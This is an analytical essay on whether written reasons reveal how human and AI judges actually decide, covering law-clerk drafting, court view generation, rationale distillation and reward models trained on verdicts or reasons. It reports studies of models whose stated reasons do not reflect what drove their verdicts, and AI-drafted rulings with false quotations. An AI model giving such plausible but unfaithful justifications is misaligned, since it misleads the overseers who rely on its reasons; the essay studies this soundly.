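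Even when writing an opinion works as judges describe, it prevents only verdicts that nobody can justify, such as those Judge Bridlegoose reached by rolling dice. In the general's appeal, a judge could easily write an opinion for either result. Taking time to write might still have cooled a judge's dislike of the Serb, as it seems to have done with the official in the bribery case, but only if the judge personally took that time.

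### When somebody else writes the draft

Judges often don't write their own opinions. Between 1960 and 2003, annual filings in the US federal courts of appeals rose from 3,899 to 60,661, and Oldfather reports that most judges now edit opinions drafted by their law clerks, who are typically recent law graduates. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, calls these opinions "ratified rationalizations", meaning that someone else writes the justification and the judge endorses it afterwards.

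Suppose a judge tells a clerk to find for a landlord who gave ten days' notice instead of the required thirty, and the clerk notices the problem. The clerk can tell the judge that they can't write an opinion that justifies the ruling, or can obscure the problem with a phrase like "adequate notice in the circumstances". A young clerk who needs a reference has some incentive to obscure it. The judge then reads a finished draft that hides the problem they would have run into if they had written the opinion themselves.

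Posner thought that even heavy editing could not replace writing from scratch. According to *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), he believed that whoever writes the first draft controls the final product more than the editor realises, and that writing is a way to discover ideas as well as record them. Some experimental evidence is consistent with this view. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), the published version of his work on the bribery case, Liu added a study in which judges delegated the reason-writing, much as they would to a clerk, and found that delegation reinforced their biases. One possible explanation is that judges who expect someone else to find the reasons feel less need to check that good reasons exist.

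AI makes this kind of help available to every judge at almost no cost. Re begins with Colin Birss, an English appeal judge who said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in his judgment. Birss already knew what the paragraph should say, so he could check it easily and lost little by not writing it himself. The risk is greater when a judge has a verdict but doesn't yet know whether the law supports it.

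Two American rulings from 2025 show how little checking a draft may get. That July, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew a ruling after lawyers complained of errors, including false quotations. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. The errors were crude enough that the lawyers could catch them by looking up the sources.

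Re is more worried about AI that writes well. He predicts that judicial writing will become less deliberative and that AI will be able to support almost any conclusion in a contested case. Readers who know this may pay less attention to an opinion's reasoning than to who the judge is and what the ruling will do. Re presents this as speculation, and he also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which rival AIs produce the best argument for each side and the right answer, or the lack of one, becomes clear. A judge could try that today by asking for both opinions before voting. If the opinion for the landlord repeatedly has trouble accounting for the thirty days, the judge has learned what writing it personally would have revealed. The judge would miss this by voting first and asking only for an opinion that supports the vote.

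### Disclosure and correction

An opinion can disclose the grounds of a verdict, and writing it can correct the verdict. These functions are largely independent. A judge whose opinion never mentions the hunch behind it may have abandoned earlier hunches after failing to justify them in writing. In that case, the writing improved the decisions but disclosed little about them. Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" disclosed the ground of his verdict, but writing it hardly tested that ground.

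A drafter can disclose only what the judge passes on. A clerk who has discussed the case with the judge may know a good deal about the judge's reasoning, but one who receives only a file and the word "affirm" is like a separate writer. Even then, drafting the opinion can correct a mistake if problems with the draft can change the verdict.

A small model shows what this requires. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the judge first reaches verdict $v$, and $a(v)$ the probability that the drafter then produces an acceptable opinion for it. If the draft fails, the case goes back and the judge decides afresh, with the same probabilities as before. The verdict that finally stands has probability

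$$P(v) = \frac{p(v)\,a(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,a(u)},$$

where the sum runs over all the possible verdicts $u$.

In the ten-day notice case, suppose a tired judge finds for the landlord with probability 0.70. A scrupulous clerk can write an acceptable opinion for the landlord one time in ten and for the tenant nine times in ten. If the judge decides the case again whenever the clerk's draft fails, the landlord's chance of winning falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. If the clerk has to hand in an opinion whatever the verdict, the landlord's chance stays at 0.70.

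Permission to send the case back is not enough if drafts fail equally often for the right verdict and the wrong one. If a drafter replaces the clerk and can write an acceptable opinion for either side nine times in ten, the landlord's chance is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27), which is 0.70 again.

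## Training a separate writer of reasons

By 2018, programs could already predict the charge from the facts of a criminal case, but they didn't explain their predictions. In *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write only the reasons, leaving the choice of charge to a judge or one of those programs. They worked with Chinese criminal judgments, which contain a passage called the court view. This passage gives the court's reasons and then the charge they support, such as theft or intentional injury. Researchers call the network's task court view generation.

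### Court views

The model searches for the most probable reasons $r$ given the facts $x$ and a charge $v$ that is already fixed:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r P(r \mid x, v).$$

Ye and colleagues downloaded published judgments from a government website and cut them up at stock phrases. The paragraph beginning "our court identified that" supplied the facts, and the words between "our court hold that" and the charge supplied the reasons. This produced 153,706 training cases, each with one defendant and one charge. The facts ran to about 220 words on average and the reasons to about 31. For each case the training minimises

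$$-\sum_j \log P(r_j \mid r_{<j}, x, v),$$

where $r_j$ is the $j$-th word of the real court view and $r_{<j}$ is everything before it. The writer therefore learns to continue a court view as the court did, and during training the charge is always the one the court chose.

Much of the court view's content comes from the charge. Descriptions of intentional and negligent homicide can look much alike, because both report a killing and often leave out the motive. The court view has to mention the motive, since the charge depends on it. Once the writer has the charge, it can add an intention to kill that the facts never stated. This makes the imitation better, but the writer has inferred the intention from the charge, when the intention is supposed to support the charge.

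Ye and colleagues also tested false charges, using a case in which the defendant had slightly injured somebody. When they gave the writer a charge of intentional homicide, it wrote that the defendant had intentionally and illegally deprived someone of life, causing one person slight injury. When they gave it negligent homicide, it wrote that he had negligently caused the slight injury. They suggest that such mismatches could warn people that a predicted charge is unreliable. That seems right when the charge contradicts a stated fact. But when the charge depends on a motive that the facts omit, there is no mismatch to notice, and the writer will produce a smooth court view for whichever charge it is given.

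### What a high score measures

Ye and colleagues scored the writer with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and word sequences its text shares with the real court view. The writer scored 45.8 on one version of BLEU and 67.7 on one version of ROUGE. Copying the reasons from a random case with the same charge, ignoring the facts, scored 24.9 and 49.3. Court views are formulaic. For example, those for theft usually begin with the defendant's intention of illegal possession. Human raters gave the writer 4.54 out of 5 for getting the facts right and judged 72% of its court views fit for use.

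The overlap scores rose and fell with the raters' scores across the systems that Ye and colleagues compared. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose not to report BLEU for explanations, because it correlates poorly with human judgment and a case may have many valid explanations. The difference in genre may explain the disagreement, since explanations of everyday questions vary much more than court views do.

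Overlap does not measure faithfulness in either genre. If a program picks the charge from the defendant's home town and the writer then reproduces the real court view word for word, the overlap score is perfect even though the text never mentions the home town. The real court view may also omit what influenced the human judge, as the opinions in the general's appeal apparently did. Overlap is only a rough guide to soundness, too. "The defendant intentionally caused one person's death" and "the defendant negligently caused one person's death" share six of their seven words but support different charges.

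Newer systems have mostly kept these scores but changed where the charge comes from. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Event Grounded Criminal Court View Generation with Cooperative (Large) Language Models*, still assumed that a judge or a prediction program would supply it. Hou and Zeng (2025), in *ShiZhi*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters on more than 110,000 cases to write the whole court view, including the charge, from the facts alone. The right charge appeared in 86.48% of its court views, up from 16.29% before this training. This shows that the model usually names the same charge as the court, although Hou and Zeng take it as a sign of strong legal reasoning. The model writes the reasons before the charge, but it could have selected the charge before writing them.

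A follow-up gives some evidence that naming a charge and writing a court view are separate skills. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Lightweight Large Language Models for Court View Generation*, tested several newer small models before and after fine-tuning. On one dataset, a Qwen model named the right charge in about 60% of cases before fine-tuning, but its court views shared almost no wording with the real ones (a ROUGE score of 2.6). A Gemma model had a higher ROUGE score before fine-tuning, 19.2, but named the right charge in fewer than 6% of cases, partly because it used the wrong legal terms. Fine-tuning raised both models above 90% on charges and to ROUGE scores of about 75. Since the two skills seem to start out separate, fine-tuning could improve both without making either depend on the other.

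Another problem is that the facts in these datasets come from the finished judgment, so they were not available before the court decided. Medvedeva (2025) raises this objection in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, repeating it from earlier work with McBride and applying it to Ye and colleagues by name. On this view, a system that works from such facts predicts nothing, and its reasons are "explanations for non-predictions". A court that has chosen a charge will recount the facts that bear on it. In the eviction disputes, a published judgment would describe the rent arrears and the tenant's savings, but would be unlikely to mention that one letter was politer. A writer trained on such summaries could not cite politeness even if it had decided every case.

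The objection matters less for the other use Ye and colleagues had in mind, saving judges the work of drafting. A judge who has already found the facts and chosen the charge needs a draft, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the system predicted nothing.

### Replacing the judge

Even if developers fix all of these problems, so that the writer works from the original file, writes very well, and gives only sound reasons, those reasons still won't help an overseer learn how the judge decides. The writer would give the same reasons if a different judge returned the same verdict.

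Recall that Model A decides eviction disputes by hardship and Model B by the politeness of the letters. An overseer knows that one of them is in use but not which. After reading the file $x$, the verdict $v$ and the reasons $r$, the overseer should update by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x,v,r)}{P(B \mid x,v,r)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(v \mid x,A)}{P(v \mid x,B)} \times \frac{P(r \mid x,v,A)}{P(r \mid x,v,B)}.$$

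The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the reasons. A separate writer produces $r$ from $x$ and $v$ alone, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the ratio is 1.

Suppose the overseer starts at even odds and each model follows its own rule 95% of the time. In most disputes, the tenant would suffer more and also wrote the more polite letter. Both models then find for the tenant with probability 0.95, so the verdict contributes a factor of 0.95/0.95 = 1. If the writer responds with a paragraph about hardship 80% of the time, the paragraph contributes 0.80/0.80 = 1, and the odds stay even.

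In another dispute, the tenant would suffer more but the landlord wrote the politer letter. A verdict for the tenant has probability 0.95 under Model A and 0.05 under Model B, so it favors Model A by a factor of 19. After seeing this verdict, the overseer should be 95% confident that Model A is in use. The paragraph about hardship again contributes a factor of 1, so all of the new confidence comes from the verdict.

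Reading more paragraphs doesn't help, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. If the models wrote their own reasons, and Model A cited hardship in 90% of its paragraphs and Model B in 60%, each mention of hardship would multiply the odds in favor of Model A by 1.5. Ten independent mentions would multiply them by about 58.

The argument assumes that the overseer has the file. Someone who sees only the verdict and the paragraph may learn from the paragraph that the tenant was rude, and can then work out that a verdict for the tenant points to Model A. They could have learned the same fact about the case from the file.

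### Reasons that follow the verdict more closely

One response is to bind the writer more tightly to the verdict. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, trained a Predictor that gives the verdict and a separate Rationalizer that explains it. They worried that the Rationalizer might ignore the verdict and explain from the case alone. So they added a second term to its training loss:

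$$L = L_{\text{reasons}} - \lambda\, H(r \mid x).$$

Here $H(r \mid x)$ is the writer's uncertainty about each word of the explanation when the verdict is masked. Minimising the loss raises that uncertainty, so the writer learns to make no definite predictions about the explanation until it receives a verdict.

To test the effect, they gave the writer every possible verdict on the same case and counted how often all the explanations differed. With the extra term, the share rose from 87.7% to 93.7% for the Rationalizer, and from 78.4% to 88.7% for a single model trained on the outputs of both. An ordinary model trained to produce verdict and explanation together reached only 72.6%, so it sometimes gave the same explanation for opposite verdicts, a defect that the method reduces.

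Veerubhotla and colleagues describe the result as greater faithfulness, but it is closer to good advocacy, because a writer with a perfect score has a different case ready for each side. A clerk who told the judge that an opinion "won't write" would do badly on this test, although that clerk might be more useful. The extra term also doesn't affect the replacement argument. If the Predictor starts deciding by politeness but returns the same verdicts, the Rationalizer writes the same explanations.

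*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) similarly counts a model's reasons as faithful if another language model finds that they support the answer the model gave. A separate writer that always argues for the verdict it received would pass this test easily. The test is useful for identifying reasons that contradict the verdict, but it cannot identify Model B's paragraphs about hardship as unfaithful.

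### When a writer can tell judges apart

The replacement argument fails if the writer gets information about the judge in another way, such as by training on this judge's record. Suppose developers reward the writer for reasons that help a reader predict Model B's verdicts in other disputes. A reader who expects Model B to follow hardship will be right in 90% of disputes, and one who expects it to follow politeness will be right in nearly all of them. Training then favours reasons that mention politeness.

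The record has to include disputes in which hardship and politeness favor different sides, and only a tenth of disputes are like that. A random sample of 20 has about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of including none. The writer also describes the judge it trained on, so if someone replaces that judge with Model A, the writer will keep citing politeness until it trains on the new record. Training on many of the judge's verdicts isn't enough either. The Rationalizer trained on thousands of the Predictor's verdicts, but its loss didn't reward an accurate account of how the Predictor reached them.

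The other option is to give the writer access to the judge's internal state $h$. The writer then produces reasons with probability $P(r \mid x, v, h)$. Since $h$ can differ between Models A and B even when the verdict doesn't, the likelihood ratio can differ from 1. But access doesn't guarantee this. If the writer's training examples are all paragraphs by housing lawyers, it can imitate them perfectly well while ignoring $h$.

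### One model with two tasks

A model that gives both the verdict and the reasons would seem to have all the access it needs. A popular way of training one comes from Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. They prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to answer questions and explain its answers, and then trained much smaller students on the results. A prefix on each question tells the student whether to produce the label or the rationale. The loss adds the two tasks together:

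$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the rationales count. The purpose was to get better labels from less data, and it worked. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, a student with 220 million parameters went from 43.58% to 49.58% correct. When Hsieh and colleagues instead trained the student to write the rationale and then the label as a single text, it scored 43.50%, no better than with labels alone.

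The finished student can give a label without writing a rationale. If someone asks for a rationale, the student receives the question and the rationale prefix but not its earlier label, which a separate writer would see. It could therefore find for the landlord when given the label prefix and then argue for the tenant when given the rationale prefix. The training examples could contain the same mismatch where people supplied the labels, because PaLM wrote the rationales.

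A model can base its label and its rationale on different grounds even when the same weights produce both. For example, a teacher that decides by hardship labels 90 eviction disputes, and in all of them the side that would suffer more also wrote the politer letter. One student learns to label by hardship and another by politeness, and both copy the teacher's paragraphs about hardship equally well. The two students have the same $L_{\text{label}}$ and the same $L_{\text{rationale}}$, so their total loss is the same for every value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ can improve the paragraphs, but no term in the loss compares them with whatever produced the label. If ten disputes are added in which the side that would suffer more wrote the less polite letter, the second student's label loss will rise, and it would rise even if the training data had no rationales.

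In practice the first student may well be more likely. To write about hardship, a network must pick out the facts that show it, and once it has learned to do that, it can use the same facts to produce the label. This is probably part of why the rationales improve the labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for such sharing in models of the same family that write a label and then an explanation. They added noise to the model's input to see whether labels and explanations got worse together, and compared which input words mattered most to each. The models did fairly well on both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues consider this kind of association necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They warn that a large enough network could learn both tasks without relying on shared information.

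### What students take from rationales

If rationales improve the labels, it is natural to think that the student has learned to reason. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by moving the rationales and then scrambling them. They trained three small students on multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. These are the results for the smallest, GPT-2, on one set of questions:

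| Training text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.20 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.92 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.56 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.56 |

The student did best when the rationale came after the label, so the student could not use it to work out the answer at test time. Scrambling the words of these rationales barely hurt performance. In one example, a rationale about why a bodybuilder throws faster than a nerd became "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a into", and so on. A handful of important words worked about as well as the whole rationale. The student seems to have learned which ideas go with which answers, such as strength with throwing, without needing an argument. A student learning to judge evictions could likewise learn to associate the word "savings" with a particular verdict.

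The last row shows that the rationale's position matters. A student that writes its rationale first has to continue from it, so a scrambled rationale ruins the answer. But a student may also write a coherent rationale and then make little use of it. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained students with three billion parameters to reason first, then replaced half the words in each student's rationale at random before the student answered. For a student trained on human-written rationales, accuracy on one dataset fell by only 1.1 percentage points. That student had learned a shortcut from the question to the answer. Larger students were more accurate and relied on their rationales less.

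Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the teacher models. They read 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 37% did not justify the answer, so a student trained on them could learn to treat rationales and answers as unrelated. Their main remedy was to have the teacher also argue for a wrong answer, and to train the student to give that answer when it received that argument. The student could then no longer ignore the rationale and answer from the question alone. Students trained this way followed their rationales more closely and were about as accurate as before.

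This ties the verdict to the reasons, but leaves open what determines the reasons. A student could write a paragraph about one side's hardship because that side wrote the politer letter, and then base its verdict on the paragraph. Changing the paragraph would change the verdict, but the verdict would still have depended on politeness.

These earlier experiments used small students and short rationales. Developers now often train students on long worked solutions, and these students seem to use what they write. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), distilled reasoning models changed their first answer after reasoning in 65% of cases on average, often correcting a mistake. Ordinary instruction-trained models and reasoning models trained without distillation changed theirs in about 25% of cases. The SCOTT result therefore does not generalize to all students, though a changed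 answer shows only that the text as a whole made a difference.

Better answers do not guarantee better reasons either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) finds that a student model answered medical questions more accurately after distillation than before, but the individual steps of its reasoning became less reliable. Doctors may read those steps, and developers may train other models on them, so errors in them can do harm whether or not the steps are faithful. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) finds that distillation also improved answers to questions about scientific documents but made those answers depend less on the supplied evidence.

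The most direct modern test of writing towards a known verdict comes from mathematics. When a model cannot solve a training problem, developers often show it the correct answer, ask for a solution that reaches it, and train on the solutions that do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had one model write solutions to 935 problems both with and without seeing the answer, then trained a student model on each set. Every solution in both sets reached the right answer. The student trained on solutions written without seeing the answer scored 95.1% on a standard mathematics test, and the other scored 78.9%. On olympiad problems the gap was 27 points.

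The instruction to argue towards the answer caused most of the damage. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%, compared with about 94% under more neutral instructions. Solutions written towards the answer tended to state it early, and the student learned to do the same, which is of little use when it doesn't yet know the answer.

Lee and colleagues found no such penalty on multiple-choice questions. This agrees with the results of Wadhwa and colleagues, whose students also chose from a list and gained from scrambled reasons. An eviction dispute has two possible verdicts, so it resembles a multiple-choice question in form. If the result carries over, a developer could train a judge on reasons written to fit a given verdict and see no loss of accuracy to warn of a problem. However, none of these experiments tested moral or legal verdicts.

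### Verdicts that may use only the selected reasons

A different design restricts what the judge can read. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, called FRESH. A first model reads the whole document and scores each word for importance. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the best continuous passage, typically 10% to 30% of the text. A separate classifier, trained only on such extracts, then gives the verdict. Because the classifier never receives the rest of the document, the extract must contain all the text it used, even if the importance scores aren't faithful.

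The guarantee reduces accuracy somewhat. Jain and colleagues report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a classifier misses a category or wrongly assigns it. On film reviews, the best version scored 0.94, against 0.95 for a classifier with the full text. The scores were 0.81 and 0.90 on short sentences that express an opinion, and 0.68 and 0.73 on reports of medical trials. The loss seems tolerable when a few phrases are enough to determine the answer, as in most film reviews.

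Many value judgments have to weigh facts from across the file, and the important consideration may not appear in any one sentence. One could let the first model write its reasons freely and give the classifier only those. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on everyday questions and found that it reduced accuracy substantially. Even with human-written reasons, a classifier that received the reasons and the answer options, but not the question, was right 68.63% of the time, compared with 80.84% when it also had the question. With model-written reasons and no question, it was right 45.45% of the time. People write reasons for readers who already know the question, so the reasons leave much of it out.

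FRESH does let an overseer rule out some explanations of a verdict, which a separate writer of reasons cannot do. If the extract contains the tenant's bank balance and nothing from either letter, the classifier cannot have compared the letters' tone. But the extractor had access to both letters, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show why the extractor selected a particular extract or how the classifier used it. An extractor that favours polite people could pass on the bank balance of whichever side wrote the nicer letter. The classifier would then decide on hardship alone, even though the letters' tone determined which balance it received.

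## Rewarding the verdict, the reasons or both

Developers can instead let a judge read the whole case and reward it for good reasons as well as good verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* on generative reward models, which compare two answers to a prompt, write out their reasons and then choose the better answer. Developers usually reward such a model only for agreeing with the human verdict. They then use its verdicts to train other models, so a habit of deciding for poor reasons can spread.

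### Turning human reasons into a checklist

Wang and colleagues took their human reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference in free text. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into single points, merge duplicates and drop anything vague or contradictory.

In one case, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Three experts commented on two possible replies, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three criticisms of the first reply. The reply suggested without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, might have called himself "mesmerized", never directly refuted the claim about hypnosis, and digressed into the difference between metaphors and literal statements. GPT-5 discarded the remark that the other reply was "less subjective", on the grounds that this was itself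 a subjective opinion.

The resulting test set has 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. Each has three to seven human points, with an average of 4.37. The researchers checked 93 cases by hand and found that the points matched what the experts had written.

A model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists. It gives human reason $i$ and model reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if they make the same point with the same evidence and 0 if the model's reason misses the point, contradicts it or is too vague. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several human points. The pairing $\pi$ with the highest total gives

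$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}.$$

Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons recovered over $N$ comparisons:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|},$$

where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons in comparison $k$.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the score with a request for advertisements for a game called Tips. The user wanted the ads to mention playing in advance and set a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, all preferred answer B to answer A. The experts made four points: A never named the product, A used hashtags, A broke the limit, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. The larger model, o3, identified all of these except the hashtags, including the flaw in B, so it scored 3/4. The smaller o3-mini listed B's emojis, clear labels and heading, "Under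 100 Characters", as strengths. It did not check whether the ads were that short, and it scored 0/4.

Over the whole test set, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest consistency score among the 19 models tested was only about 0.4. That score is hard to interpret without a human benchmark, because a second group of experts might also notice different faults. The choice of matching model seems to matter little, since two quite different ones gave nearly identical scores.

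### Multiplying the two rewards

For training, Wang and colleagues turned the matches into a reward that also depends on their order:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k \cdot I(k).$$

Here $I(k)$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason has a human match and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that have one. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and a model finds three of them. If these are the first, second and fourth on its list, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.69. If they are the third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. An unmatched reason near the top therefore lowers the reward a lot, but one placed after the last match doesn't change it.

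They then multiplied this by the usual reward for the verdict, which is 1 if the model agrees with the human verdict and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons, and a right verdict earns nothing if none of its reasons match.

The training algorithm samples eight judgments of each comparison and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight verdicts are right, the verdict-only reward gives every judgment a 1, and the model learns nothing from that comparison. The combined reward can still give one judgment 0.69 and another 0.36, so it keeps improving the reasons after the model has learned the verdict.

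When the verdicts differ, training on the verdict alone reinforces everything in the successful judgments, including any poor reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking is only weakly connected to this reward. A model can stop checking carefully and rely on superficial cues that give the right verdict about as often.

### What each reward did

The researchers trained models identically except for the reward. The creative-writing test in the table uses 207 comparisons from a different group of annotators, so it measures how far the effect extends beyond the training domain. One-sided praise means praising one answer without comparing it with the other.

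| Measure | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| One-sided praise (% of reasons) | 17.76 | 61.97 | 0.05 |

Throughout training, the two rewards produced almost equally accurate verdicts on the training task. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed that one model's reasons were getting worse.

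Wang and colleagues think the rise in one-sided praise suggests that the model often picks a winner and then praises it. That is possible, but praise is also an easy kind of reason to write, and the figure doesn't show when the model decided. The fall to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 had instructions to keep only points about problems, so the human checklists consist of criticisms. A model that learns to match them will stop praising answers, however it reaches its verdicts.

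The combined reward raised consistency by 0.121 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 outside the training domain. Much of what the model learned may have been which faults these experts tend to mention in these kinds of answers. In creative writing, the combined reward helped mainly by avoiding the decline that the verdict-only reward caused.

The combined reward also led to better verdicts on two outside benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences without being misled by style, and JudgeBench tests it on hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Using the combined reward instead of verdict-only training raised the scores of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. The scores of a model with 30 billion parameters rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on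 JudgeBench.

The researchers then used the larger judges to train another language model. On the creative-writing part of a benchmark called Arena Hard v2, that model scored 69.1% when trained with the combined judge and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted them, which the reward didn't penalize. In an eviction dispute, such a model could list the tenant's illness, savings and children, exactly as an expert would, and then find for the landlord. Wang and colleagues mention this result only briefly and give no figures, but it is useful because it shows that a model's verdict can contradict its reasons even when they come first and resemble human reasons.

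*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of models that judge persuasive images, observes that a reward for the verdict alone gives full credit to a correct verdict even when the stated reasons contradict it. The study's most consistent student models were trained on reasons that a teacher model wrote after seeing the correct verdict. Their reasons agreed with their verdicts about seven percentage points more often than those of a model rewarded for verdicts alone. Training on reasons written to fit a known verdict can therefore make a model more consistent without necessarily making it more faithful.

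### A second comparison

Whether verdict-only training worsens a model's reasons seems to depend on the model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a judge's right verdicts whose reasons missed the decisive points in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters, but lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, for a model with 8 billion.

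When Lai and colleagues rewarded a correct verdict only if its reasons also passed, the shares were 29.2% for the larger model and 34.6% for the smaller one. The larger model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 76.3%, compared with 75.5% after verdict-only training, and the smaller one's was 73.1%, compared with 72.9%. A reward can evidently improve a judge's reasons considerably while hardly changing the accuracy of its verdicts.

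Still, ignoring the reasons may do practical harm. Lai and colleagues compared two existing judges with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3. The judge with 74.7% accuracy missed the decisive points in 59.0% of its correct verdicts, while the judge with 74.1% accuracy missed them in 40.0%. They used each judge to train a copy of the same language model. Rewards rose steadily for both copies, but the copy trained by the judge with worse reasons became much worse at its tasks. The judges also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude that the reasons caused the decline. But two judges with similar accuracy may not be equally safe to train against.

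The reference explanations also have a weakness, because some may give reasons that no human used to reach the verdict. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined comments from several human experts. But where a dataset contained only verdicts, Gemini received the correct verdict and wrote its own reasons for it. A judge trained to match those reasons learns to agree with Gemini about how to defend a verdict.

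### Agreement with experts and influence on the verdict

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which in practice means reasons that are not on the experts' list. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that pursues some other goal and behaves well during training to avoid correction. The results give no sign that o3-mini was hiding anything. If emojis and labels did influence its verdict on the advertisements, the reasons it gave were faithful, and its score of zero reflected poor judgment.

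The combined reward cannot distinguish a faithful justification from a good imitation because, as in two-task distillation, nothing compares the stated reasons with whatever produced the verdict. Suppose experts always decide eviction disputes by hardship and say so. Models A and B both learn to write the experts' reasons well enough to earn an $R_{\text{rationale}}$ of 0.8, but Model B still decides by the politeness of the letters. Model A's verdict is right in all 100 disputes and Model B's in 90. Their averages are 1 and 0.9 under the verdict-only reward, and 0.8 and 0.72 under the combined reward, which is the same ratio. Under both rewards, Model B scores lower than Model A only in the ten disputes where its verdict is wrong.

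Learning the reasons may well change how a model decides, because work done for the reasons, such as counting an ad's characters, can also inform the verdict. The gains on JudgeBench fit this explanation, since a model could hardly get better at hard questions about code just by writing more like an expert. But the gains don't show whether the verdict depended on the listed reasons or both came from the same improved checking. In *R-Align*'s HelpSteer3 results, the reasons improved much more than the verdicts, which is a reason not to assume either.

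The human reasons may also be unfaithful, as with the judges in the general's appeal. HelpSteer3's experts could prefer an answer for its confident tone and then cite its accuracy as the reason. A model trained to match both the preference and the explanation would learn the experts' bias and their way of justifying it, and could earn a perfect score on rationale consistency by doing so.

### Rewarding support instead of agreement

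Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to human checklists for a different reason. A justification may differ from the checklist and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on false claims. Their method, DeCert, checks whether a justification's claims are true of the two answers, follow from one another, cover the important differences, and are enough to support the verdict. It uses no reference explanations.

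The check on support assumes the worst about anything the justification leaves out. Let $d_k$ run from −1, if B is better on criterion $k$, to 1, if A is better, and let $\omega_k$ be the weight of that criterion. The support for a verdict in favour of A is

$$\min_{d}\sum_k \omega_k d_k,$$

where the minimum covers every comparison that is compatible with the verified claims. For general conversation, Sun and colleagues give correctness and following instructions a weight of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. A justification that establishes only that A is clearer gets 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, because B could be better in every other respect. One that establishes that A is more correct and follows the instructions better gets 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The result is positive, so the verdict stands whatever the facts about completeness and clarity.

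In training, DeCert ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. When all the sampled judgments have the right verdict, it teaches the model to prefer the best-supported justification over the worst-supported one. This training raised agreement with the human checklists from 0.206 to 0.262, measured by a version of the reward Wang and colleagues used, even though the model was never trained on human reasons. Good support and agreement with experts therefore overlap to some extent.

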